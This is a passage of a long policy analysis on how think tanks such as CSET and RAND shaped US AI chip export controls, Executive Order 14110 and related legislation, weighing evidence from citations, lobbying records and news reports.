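Most of the revisions affected obligations that no commenter had addressed. Some were minor edits, but with such a high rate of revision, a rule change that follows a think tank's request does not by itself show that the request caused it. If an agency revises half of its text anyway, many requests will appear to succeed.

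Researchers can also measure success directly. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord identified coalitions of groups that lobbied on federal rules and coded by hand whether each coalition got the outcome it sought. This is a good measure of who wins, but a coalition that wants what the agency has already planned will win without influencing anyone, so researchers still have to rule out other causes.

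### Citations and party lines

Citation studies cover Congress as well as agency rules. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) traced links among about 2 million policy documents from 1998 to 2021, produced by more than 200 think tanks and 100 government bodies. When government bodies cited documents that referred to scientific papers, those documents came most often from think tanks, ahead of other government bodies and international organisations. Most of the cited documents that did not refer to scientific papers came from government bodies.

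This is strong evidence that think tanks carry research into government. But congressional committees tended to cite think tanks that shared the majority party's outlook. A citation could mean that a committee learned from a friendly think tank, or that it already knew what it wanted and looked for a report to support it.

The parties also rely on different research. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), examined 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological position. They assigned committee documents to the party in control and think tanks to the left or right. Only 5 to 6 percent of the scientific papers in the data were cited by both sides, compared with the 12 to 13 percent expected if party had made no difference.

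The percentage is low partly because a paper with only one citation cannot have citations from both sides. Furnas and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with papers that had at least two citations. Both parties in Congress cited 31 percent of these papers, compared with an expected 59 percent. Think tanks on both sides cited 21 percent, compared with an expected 51 percent.

Differences in subject matter explain only part of the gap. Furnas and colleagues compared two reports on the minimum wage, one from the left-of-centre Urban Institute and one from the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute. The first cited research on how a higher minimum wage affects income distribution, and the second cited research almost entirely on jobs. Only one of the 62 papers cited appeared in both reports.

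The division may be especially sharp in the research behind AI policy. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) found that the share of computer science papers cited by both sides was only 20 to 25 percent of the expected level, compared with roughly half in economics.

The studies of party overlap left out centrist and non-ideological think tanks, so the division among all think tanks is probably smaller. The data also end by 2021, before ChatGPT made AI a prominent subject in Congress. Still, if think-tank research regularly changed politicians' minds, one would expect the two parties to cite more of the same research. The pattern fits better with politicians choosing research that supports their existing position. Such research can still matter, for example by helping a committee's chair persuade undecided members,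 but counting citations cannot detect this.

### Advice that leaves no public record

All of these studies depend on published documents, but much of a think tank's work with officials is private. According to Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski, law professors who study rulemaking, agencies make many of their most important decisions well before they publish a proposed rule. Agencies generally most need outside information and are most open to alternatives at this stage, but most research treats this stage as a "black box".

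Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe organised groups that respond to comment periods with massive submissions, seemingly aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. The same groups often have extensive influence before the formal process begins. A think tank's public comment may therefore repeat advice that officials accepted or rejected months earlier.

The gap is wider still for AI policy, where chip export controls often take effect before the public can formally comment. A briefing on an unpublished draft, a phone call between former colleagues, or a sentence that a sponsored fellow adds to a bill would not appear in any of the datasets. Well-connected organisations also have less need to argue in public, so studies of comments probably understate their influence most.

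Fan and Yao's results fit this possibility. The EPA revised thousands of obligations, and no public comment had addressed most of them. Some of those changes may have come from private meetings and others from the agency's own second thoughts, but readers can't tell which from the published texts.

Process tracing can recover part of the private record. Freedom of information requests produce emails and calendars from federal agencies, though the law does not cover Congress. Journalists sometimes obtain more, as Politico did with Alstott's email. Interviews can fill other gaps, but officials may prefer to present a decision as their own, and outside advisers have a reason to exaggerate their part in it.

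Measurements of influence also have a selection problem that better records would not fix. People usually start with an existing rule and look for a think tank that proposed it; they seldom start with a set of proposals and count how many led to anything. The first method makes think tanks look more powerful because it leaves out the proposals that failed.

### Why think tanks' own reports overstate

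Think tanks publish accounts of their achievements, mostly for donors, and these tend to list evidence that officials received their advice or that the advice came before a decision. In a fairly careful example, its letter to supporters about 2022, CSET reports that the Biden administration made it easier for some foreign technology workers to get visas in January of that year, and adds that CSET "first made these and other analytic recommendations in 2019 and 2020". Even if nobody else had made them earlier, this would show only that CSET's advice came before the decision. Employers and universities had long wanted similar changes.

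The letter also calls the CHIPS and Science Act "a major milestone" in CSET's four years of work on chip supply chains. A reader could easily get the impression that CSET caused Congress to pass the law, but the letter doesn't say so, and chip makers had lobbied hard for the law.

Another item is true but could mislead readers about CSET's influence. In October 2022 CSET published a report on inconsistent government rules for buying communications equipment. According to the letter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) cited the report when it banned new sales of certain equipment. The citation shows that the FCC knew of the report, but Congress had already ordered the FCC to adopt such a ban in the Secure Equipment Act of 2021, which became law eleven months before the report appeared. The report may have affected details of the ban or helped the FCC defend it, but the act is a much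 stronger explanation for the ban itself.

Donors encourage this kind of reporting because they want results, and a think tank can count its briefings, citations and committee appearances much more easily than the decisions it changed. CSET's letter mentions briefings for dozens of policymakers and testimony before several committees, and it ends with a request for support. A list of recommendations that officials ignored would be more informative but less likely to attract donations.

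Several think tanks can also claim credit for the same law. Each may describe its own part accurately, but a donor who believed all of them would overestimate their combined influence. Researchers may sincerely overestimate their role because they remember their own meeting with an official but did not attend the official's many other meetings.

Confidentiality can hide a think tank's influence, because one that changed an official's mind in private may be unable to mention it. Its annual report could then omit its most important success and give a full page to a citation that had no effect.

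## Chip export controls: how far research centres shaped them

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips, and told sellers to expect refusals. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes four connected restrictions. No buyer in China could get high-end AI chips, whether it was a military laboratory, an internet company or an American company's data centre. Factories in other countries that used American equipment could not make such chips for Chinese designers. Chinese factories lost access to American machines for advanced production, and Chinese toolmakers lost access to American components.

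Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, and a government can stop chips at a border more easily than software. The machines that make chips are an even better target for export controls because so few countries produce them. Khan and Flynn (2020) estimate in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan together hold more than 90 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, while China holds about 2 percent.

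The rules covered a chip only if it was a very fast processor that could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, as large AI data centres require. China could still buy chips for video game consoles. Chip makers label each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer technology. For processors, the limits on chipmaking machines began at about 16 nanometres, and China's most advanced factory had just reached 14.

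### From CSET's papers to the rules

Carrick Flynn, a CSET researcher, argued for tighter controls on chip technology in February 2020. Two months later he and Saif Khan published a fuller plan. They wanted the three toolmaking countries to stop licensing exports to China of lithography machines that could make chips of 45 nanometres or smaller, and to refuse licences for other tools that China could not replace. They estimated that China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, or from 3 to 0.2 percent when adjusted for quality.

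Much of this concerned licensing practice rather than new law. Khan's October 2020 inventory for CSET shows that the United States already controlled many chipmaking tools but decided licence applications case by case. Officials usually approved them, so the controls had little effect.

| Date | Outside the executive branch | In the executive branch |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | | Commerce restricts exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company |
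| February–April 2020 | Flynn's brief, then Khan and Flynn's plan | |
| May 2020 | | Commerce extends the Huawei controls to chips that foreign factories make with American tools |
| September 2020 | Jason Matheny, CSET's director, urges a House committee to support joint controls on chipmaking tools | |
| December 2020 | | Commerce restricts exports to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer |
| January 2021 | Khan's brief on chip supply chains | |
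| March 2021 | Final report of the National Security Commission on AI; Khan testifies to the Senate | |
| By April 2021 | | Matheny and Khan hold White House posts |
| September 2022 | Nvidia and its competitor AMD disclose new limits on their sales to China | |
| October 2022 | | Commerce issues the rules |

Congress had set up the commission to advise it on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Matheny was a member while he ran CSET. The final report recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, and that Washington and its allies refuse export licences by default for the lithography machines China would need to make chips at 16 nanometres and below. This put CSET's main idea into an official document, but the commission's support for it was not fully independent, because CSET's director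 was a member.

CSET published the proposals more than a year before the rules, and they clearly reached the government. CSET's website lists a formal comment on chip supply chains that the centre sent to the Commerce Department's export bureau. Matheny and Khan, who had both argued for the controls, then worked at the White House.

### Comparing CSET's advice with the rules

The test of detail gives a more mixed answer. Khan's 2021 brief is specific enough to compare with the rules line by line.

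| Subject | Khan's recommendation | Rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chipmaking tools | Presume to refuse licences when the buyer is a Chinese factory | Presume to refuse |
| Threshold for processors | 45 nanometres is the boldest choice, but 28 or 16 would stay effective for longer | About 16 nanometres |
| Factories in China with foreign owners | Could be exempt, on conditions | Case-by-case decisions |
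| AI chips for Chinese companies | Broadly allow sales for peaceful commercial use | Presume to refuse |
| Allies | Act with all the producing countries or not at all | The United States acted alone |

The first three rows are close matches. However, Commerce had used two of these ideas before Khan's brief appeared. When it restricted exports to SMIC in December 2020, it said its default would be to refuse anything needed specifically for chips of 10 nanometres or smaller. The 16-nanometre line was also in the commission's report. Engineers could have chosen it without reading either document, because chip makers adopted a new transistor design at about that size, and the rule referred to that design.

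The last two rows cover the most controversial parts of the policy, where the government did the opposite of what Khan advised. He wrote that broad controls on chips could "severely and irreparably harm" the American chip industry. He preferred to block sales to the Chinese state, its military suppliers and companies that abused human rights. For AI chips, he proposed that sellers report their customers and that governments apply narrow controls if they found dangerous uses.

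CSIS explains why US officials rejected a distinction between military and civilian buyers in China. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university, but the university kept getting them through shell companies and used them to build new supercomputers. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which gives the army access to commercial technology, made military and civilian buyers even harder to tell apart. By 2022 the Biden administration had concluded that it could keep AI chips from the army only by keeping them from everyone in China.

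Khan was working at the National Security Council when officials made that choice, and he may have changed his mind. By late 2025 his position had moved towards the government's, and he and colleagues at IFP warned that selling advanced AI chips to China would shrink the American lead in computing power. His think-tank paper had recommended a different policy from the broad ban. If he argued for the ban in 2022, he did so as an official, perhaps with access to intelligence reports.

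### Jacobin's argument and the rival causes

Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) attributes much more influence to the research centres. Jacob Davis wrote it for the socialist magazine, which opposed the controls. Longtermists hold that protecting the distant future is a leading moral priority, and many fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Davis argues they were "key players" in the decision. He cites Schmidt's commission, the publications and testimony of Matheny, Khan and Flynn, and the White House jobs that followed. He also thinks a passage about supercomputers and nuclear weapons in the rules could have come from a CSET paper.

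A later Jacobin article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), went further and described the controls as having every sign of being "carefully directed" by CSET.

Davis is right that people with shared concerns, and largely one funder, were unusually well placed to affect this policy. But the passage on supercomputers is weak evidence, because the Obama administration restricted Intel's sales over the same worry four years before CSET opened. Khan's brief is also strong evidence against the stronger wording of 2024, since an institute that directed the rules is unlikely to have included a ban it had warned against there.

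The earlier campaign against Huawei is the most important rival explanation for the chip controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* explains that the first Trump administration mostly restricted particular Chinese companies. Bown (2021), in *The Missing Chips*, describes how it tried to cut off Huawei's chip supply in this way. In 2020 the Commerce Department began to require licences for chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment. CSIS notes that the 2022 rules used methods very similar to those that had forced Huawei's chip design subsidiary out of the market for several years.

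Khan's brief cites the Huawei rule as proof that such controls work, so on this point the government had influenced the think tank. Khan wanted officials to use these controls sparingly, but they applied them to AI chips for all of China.

Senior officials also had a strategy of their own. In a speech in September 2022, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. This went beyond the commission's minimum. Sullivan's strategy is still hard to separate from the research centres, because Khan and Tarun Chhabra, another former CSET fellow, worked on his staff. He gave the speech at an event held by an organisation that Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work.

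Congress was also pushing for tighter controls. CSIS reports that both Congress and the White House were intensely frustrated by how slowly the Commerce Department added Chinese companies to its blacklist. Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, planned to press the department on the licences it granted, according to *US restricts GPU sales to China*, an analysis from the time of the rules. The midterm elections were a month away, and officials could expect his party to win the House and demand stricter controls.

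Farrell and Newman (2023), in *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China*, dispute that there was any plan. Their view fits the Huawei episode, in which officials discovered how much power American equipment gave them, but it fits less well with the list of chokepoints that Khan had drawn up by January 2021.

CNAS also published recommendations similar to CSET's. Its *Countering China’s Technonationalism* (2020), which appeared in the same month as Khan and Flynn's plan, called for the leading democracies to take a new approach to high-end technology exports and used chips as its main example. Another CNAS report recommended deeper controls on manufacturing equipment "including component parts, with allies", and the 2022 rules did cover component parts. If CSET had published nothing, officials could have found much of the same advice at CNAS.

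The United States would therefore probably have tightened chip controls on China in the early 2020s even without CSET. The centre most likely influenced the design of the controls, and perhaps how quickly they were introduced. It gave officials a detailed account of which machines mattered and trained some of the few people who could turn that account into rules. If CSET caused the shift in emphasis from blacklisted companies to the whole supply chain, its effect was substantial, but proving this would require the internal drafts, which the government has not published.

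Some CSET researchers later had doubts about the policy. In July 2024 Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise, who had joined after the early papers, wrote a Foreign Affairs article with Charles Kupchan about the limits of the controls, according to CSET (2024). A harsher CSIS analysis from November 2024, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024), argued that broad American controls on chipmaking tools had "turbocharged" China's efforts to replace American suppliers. In 2021 Khan had given almost the same warning about acting without allies.

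### The 2023 update and the diffusion rule

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by designing slightly slower chips for China. The Commerce Department found that they offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a CSIS report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025). In October 2023 the department extended the controls to a much larger set of chips and machines.

Nvidia's products had exposed a gap in the export controls, and the government closed it with a new rule. Outside researchers helped explain the problem, but officials could see it in Nvidia's sales catalogue. CSET sent the Commerce Department a formal comment in January 2024, three months after the department had issued the rule. That was too late to influence the rule's original text, though such comments can improve later corrections.

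More controls on chipmaking equipment followed in December 2024. In January 2025, during its last full week in office, the Biden administration issued the far broader AI diffusion rule. It let close allies buy advanced chips freely, limited how many most other countries could buy, and kept the ban on sales to China. It also covered the weights of the most capable closed AI models.

Khan's role advising the Commerce Secretary again gave CSET's earlier ideas a route into the department. His 2021 brief had warned that Chinese companies might rent computing power abroad, one of the problems the diffusion rule addressed, but none of the brief's numbered options proposed a limit on chips for each country. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, published a detailed explanation of the rule within days. Nvidia and ITIF attacked the rule as harmful to American companies.

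The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect. The research behind it had not changed since January, but a new president had taken office and the officials who wrote the rule had left. Staff moving between think tanks and government had given think tanks access to the previous administration, but those people had little access to the new one.

### What the research centres argued in 2025

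In 2025 the main question was whether to let Nvidia sell China somewhat weaker chips. Nvidia had designed one, the H20, to comply with Biden's rules, but the Trump administration blocked its sale in April, then reversed the decision in July. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He argued that the United States was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none. Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) reported that Trump agreed in December to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 in return for a payment of 25 percent.

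Research centres took different sides, and many had funders with an interest in the outcome.

| Centre | Argument on chip controls | Funders with an interest |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Control tools and components more tightly, together with allies | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association, Coefficient Giving |
| IFP | Selling advanced AI chips would shrink the American lead in computing power | Coefficient Giving |
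| CSIS | Divided: one report explained the logic of the 2022 rules sympathetically, another thought unilateral tool controls were backfiring | Amazon, Qualcomm, Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association |
| AEI | Derek Scissors, an economist there, has long argued that Commerce grants too many licences | OpenAI, for a project on jobs |
| ITIF | Broad controls take revenue from American companies and help Chinese competitors grow | Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, the Semiconductor Industry Association |

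ITIF's view matches the interests of its chip-making donors, and IFP's matches the concerns of Coefficient Giving, but neither match shows whether the funding or the view came first. Donor control alone explains CNAS and CSIS less well. Both accept money from Nvidia, yet CNAS argued for tighter controls, and CSIS published opposing views while funded by a single set of donors.

Nvidia's customers also disagreed with it. The GAIN AI Act, which members of Congress tried to attach to the annual defence bill in late 2025, would have made chip makers offer their best chips to American buyers before selling them in China. Microsoft and Amazon stood to gain earlier access to scarce chips, and Oninvest's *U.S. Congress won't crack down harder on Nvidia chip sales to China* describes the bill's failure as a defeat for them. Both companies give more to CNAS than Nvidia does, so a CNAS paper supporting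 the Act would have helped two larger donors at Nvidia's expense.

### How Nvidia won in Congress and the White House

On 3 December 2025 Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. Huang met Trump and, separately, Republican senators that same day, according to Fortune (2025). The meetings were probably too late to have decided the outcome, since the news had already broken by early afternoon.

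Nvidia's longer campaign and opposition from the White House are a better explanation. TTNews' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* also reports the White House's opposition. Although Republicans had written the proposals, Nvidia had portrayed them as the work of "AI doomers", people who think AI may destroy humanity. This made the funding of some research centres an argument against bills that those centres had not necessarily written.

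A year later, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped direct a lobbying campaign worth nearly $10.5 million, partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, on whose board he had long served. According to *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), a summary of the CBS findings, the association spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, its highest total ever. Nvidia spent nearly $5 million, and its lobbying staff grew from 4 in 2022 to 34.

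Those two sums come to less than $7 million, so the larger figure must include other spending or another period. Disclosure forms do not separate work on sales to China from work on taxes or power supplies. Either total is far less than Open Philanthropy has given CSET.

Access to officials mattered more. Three people who knew about Teter's communications told CBS that he spoke with senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. No think tank is known to have had comparable contact with Lutnick, the official in charge of export licences. Nvidia could also offer the government revenue through the 25 percent payment, which a think tank's paper on the balance of computing power could not, and the president cared about the stock market and trade.

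The association also funds CNAS, CSIS and ITIF. One of its former officials said Teter had co-opted it to fight stricter controls. If that is right, checking donor lists only for Nvidia's name would miss part of the company's connection to these centres.

Nvidia had changed American policy to allow H200 chip sales to China, but it still needed licences and willing Chinese buyers. In February 2026 a Commerce official told a House committee that the company had not yet sold any H200s there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

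### The 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

No evidence has emerged that a research centre proposed or drafted the 2026 order that temporarily stopped Anthropic's foreign sales of its most capable models.

The idea of restricting exports of AI models was older. The diffusion rule had covered the weights of advanced models, and RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights had made officials more familiar with the danger of theft. But neither had proposed singling out one American company. Anthropic's dispute with the administration over military use of its models is a more obvious possible cause, although the timing alone does not prove a connection.

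### The alleged operation against Nvidia's chief

*Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* (2026) summarises a New York Times report from late October 2026 that American officials believed a Chinese intelligence asset had become close to Jensen Huang. The alleged asset, Alice Huang, was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, and was under scrutiny for possibly steering advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to the report, Trump was briefed on the findings and did nothing, partly because he did not want to disrupt Nvidia's sales. These claims remain allegations, and China rejected them, according to Euronews' *China rejects report of spy plot targeting Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026).

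By mid-November analysts expected the scandal and Democratic gains in the midterm elections to revive efforts to restrict China's access to AI infrastructure, according to The Star's *How Nvidia CEO’s troubles, US midterms may tighten China chip curbs* (2026). At the end of the month Nvidia widened its own restrictions on foreign sales, CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026). On 2 December Teter testified at a closed hearing in Congress, according to Bowell's *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push* (2026). Lawmakers were investigating allegations that Nvidia chips had reached China illegally.

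The proposals predated the scandal. In July 2026, members of Congress had added the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China, to the defence bill for 2027. By September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying to remove or weaken the act (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). White House officials sent Congress comments on possible export controls in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*. The officials may have been working on those comments before the newspaper published its story.

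This is close to Kingdon's account of a policy window. The scandal made a familiar problem urgent when bills were ready and an election had changed the politics. Years of research on smuggling and computing power may have helped prepare the bills, but one news report weakened Nvidia's position in Washington more in a month than the research had in all of 2025.

### When research made a difference

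One reason CSET had more effect in 2022 than other centres had in 2025 may be that Nvidia had fewer lobbyists in 2022. When officials wrote the first rules, the company had four, and few people in Washington understood the chip supply chain, so a small group of specialists could supply most of the analysis. By 2025 everyone involved knew what an AI chip was, Nvidia had much more to lose, and its leaders could go directly to the president.

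The president's preferences mattered at least as much. Biden's advisers already wanted to slow China's progress in AI, and CSET's research helped them do it. Trump wanted trade deals and rising share prices, and Nvidia offered both. Research seems to have worked best when it showed officials how to pursue a goal they had roughly settled on, and it was much less effective at changing the goal.

Chip tracking may become another case where research affects the design of export controls. In January 2024, researchers at CNAS proposed building security features into AI chips that could help enforce export rules. The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Foster supports, would require chip makers to make it possible to check where their chips are. The industry opposes the bill, but Nvidia privately told Foster that the requirements were technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology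 Review report that Newsroom America lists.

That admission matters because outside researchers can check a company's public objections about feasibility. But CNAS cannot take all the credit for the bill. Foster, a physicist who designed chips before he entered Congress, may have needed less help than most of his colleagues.

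## AI safety rules: the 2023 executive order, state laws and bills in Congress

AI safety rules apply directly to the labs, for example by requiring them to test a model for dangerous abilities or to tell the government how they protect it from theft. The labs therefore have more to gain or lose from the wording of these rules than from that of chip export controls, which mostly apply to the companies that make and sell hardware.

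### RAND and Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order cannot create new law, but it can tell agencies to use powers that Congress has given them. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry.

Under Section 4 of the White House's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a developer that used more than 10^26 mathematical operations to train a model had to report its training plans, its protections against theft and the results of its red-team tests, in which people try to find a model's dangerous behaviour. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

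Six weeks earlier, on 19 September, Jeff Alstott of RAND testified before a Senate subcommittee on threats from advanced technology. The hearing record lists three witnesses, from CSIS, RAND and CSET, and none from a company (U.S. Senate, 2023). Alstott's written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), recommended six actions, four on AI and two on gene synthesis, the commercial production of genetic material to order.

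| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order |
|---|---|
| Clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips: report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations on them | Owners report large clusters; cloud companies would report foreign customers who train large models |
| Models above 10^26 operations: require security measures against theft | Same threshold, but developers only report their security measures |
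| Independent assessment before, during and after training, with power to hold back unsafe models | Developers report their own test results; no power to hold back a model |
| A legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No equivalent |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines must check their customers | Standards for customer checks, enforced through conditions on federal research funding |
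| Screen synthetic genetic material longer than about 50 base pairs | Standards for screening, enforced in the same way; no length given |

Five of the six recommendations have some counterpart in Section 4, but the order adopted none in full. It left out Alstott's most far-reaching idea, that the government could hold back a dangerous model the way the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. It also omitted the licences he had proposed in the plan he circulated to congressional staff in April 2023.

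The most closely matching detail is the figure of 10^26. Alstott described it as several times more computation than anyone had used for an AI system before, so a rule set at that level would apply only to future models. But it is also a round number just above the computation used for the largest models of the day, and other people who wanted the same result could easily have chosen it.

The order's threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations per second, is a poor match for the 10,000 chips Alstott had suggested. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision then common in training, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold, or about half as many at a lower precision. Officials either received different advice on this point or decided to cover far fewer data centres.

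### What Politico reported and how RAND replied

There is much better evidence than usual that officials received RAND's advice. In December 2023 Politico published *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the article in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny. He wrote that, according to Politico, a senior information scientist at RAND (Alstott's title) and others there had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order.

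RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) also reports him saying that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers. DailyAI also wrote that RAND's consulting extended to the final documents, a claim Cruz did not make, though he had good reason to.

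The two accounts are compatible, since RAND could have submitted a long draft as an initial recommendation that officials later rewrote. Only the drafts would show how much of RAND's wording remained in the final text. RAND's drafting still makes this a much clearer case of think-tank influence than CSET's role in the chip controls, because there is no public evidence that CSET drafted anything for the government.

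The order followed Alstott's testimony by six weeks, which is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it seems. The White House had said in July 2023 that it was preparing an executive order, so much of the text probably existed by September, and RAND may already have contributed to it. In that case, Alstott's testimony would be a public version of advice he had given privately, and its resemblance to the order would show what RAND wanted but not who had the idea first. Alstott noted that his testimony built on earlier testimony by Matheny.

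Earlier company commitments and federal guidance also influenced the executive order. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had promised the White House that they would test models before release and protect model weights. Section 4 of the order required companies to report on much the same subjects. The health department had published guidance on screening orders for synthetic genes since 2010, and the executive order required officials to draw on existing guidance.

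The White House also had its own specialists, some with the same background as RAND's. While Matheny worked there, he recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET in 2021 under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan told the newspaper that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. Despite its headline, the article cautions that ties to CSET do not mean the centre or its donors dictated anyone's views.

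Biden would almost certainly have issued an AI order without RAND. ChatGPT had made AI a prominent subject, and the order has eight broad policy goals, including civil rights, immigration and consumer protection, most of which have little to do with Alstott's testimony. RAND probably influenced Section 4, most likely its technical conditions and its attention to biological weapons. Of the cases with public evidence, this is one of the clearest examples of a think tank affecting the content of an AI rule.

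### Cruz's letter

Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024, seven weeks before the presidential election. He asked RAND to explain its part in the order and name the staff who had worked on it. He also asked for a list of RAND's meetings with federal employees between June and November 2023 and all the research it had given the government since January 2021, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role*.

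These were reasonable questions for a legislator to ask, and answers would have settled much of the uncertainty about Section 4. The rest of Cruz's letter was less careful. He wrote that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations, but it omitted the safe harbour and included most of the others in weaker form. He also called Matheny "one of five members" of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, citing the company's announcement from September 2023. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a statement by Anthropic confirming that Matheny had left the trust in December 2023, nine months before the letter. He was still a trustee when Biden signed the order.

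Cruz also described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of AI companies, although it was a separate funder with its own donors. He argued more broadly that the order would let the government decide what Americans could see and say. This claim has little support in Section 4, which called for guidance on labelling AI-generated content and did not regulate political speech. He also argued that the order would protect established companies from competition, which is a claim about regulatory capture that needs its own evidence.

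Like Cruz, the House Science Committee was concerned about RAND. In December 2023, it wrote about how research from groups such as RAND might influence the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the order required to work out how to test AI models, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023).

### The order's revocation and partial return

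President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the White House (2025) notified Congress of the revocation in March. On 23 January he signed an order directing officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it.

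The US AI Safety Institute, which Biden had set up within NIST, survived the revocation. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission that put less weight on safety. Fortune (2025) had been too pessimistic in February, when it described the institute as effectively finished because the administration was reportedly about to dismiss up to 500 NIST staff.

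Trump revived part of Section 4 on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. It invites companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. But the new order concentrates on hacking, and companies may decline to take part. The Research Service warned that gaps would open if major developers declined.

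The 2026 order revived Alstott's aim of letting the government see inside the whole development of a powerful model. His testimony was probably not the reason. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving NIST access to new models for some time under voluntary agreements, and officials could see for themselves that the newest models were good at finding security flaws.

Another think tank, the America First Policy Institute, founded by former officials of Trump's first administration, praised the order on the day he signed it. In *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, the institute's AI director, Mahmood (2026), approved of testing that was "voluntary and timely". The statement responded to a finished order, so it is not evidence that the institute influenced the order.

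### California's first bill

States can act when the federal government does not, and California matters most because most of the leading labs are based there. In early 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to run safety tests, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). They would also have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to switch off the models they controlled. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that the attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

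In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, while a sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes it or helps to write and promote it. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) is their joint response to the bill's defeat. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying affiliate of a research non-profit concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Encode Justice began as a youth movement, and Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic policy.

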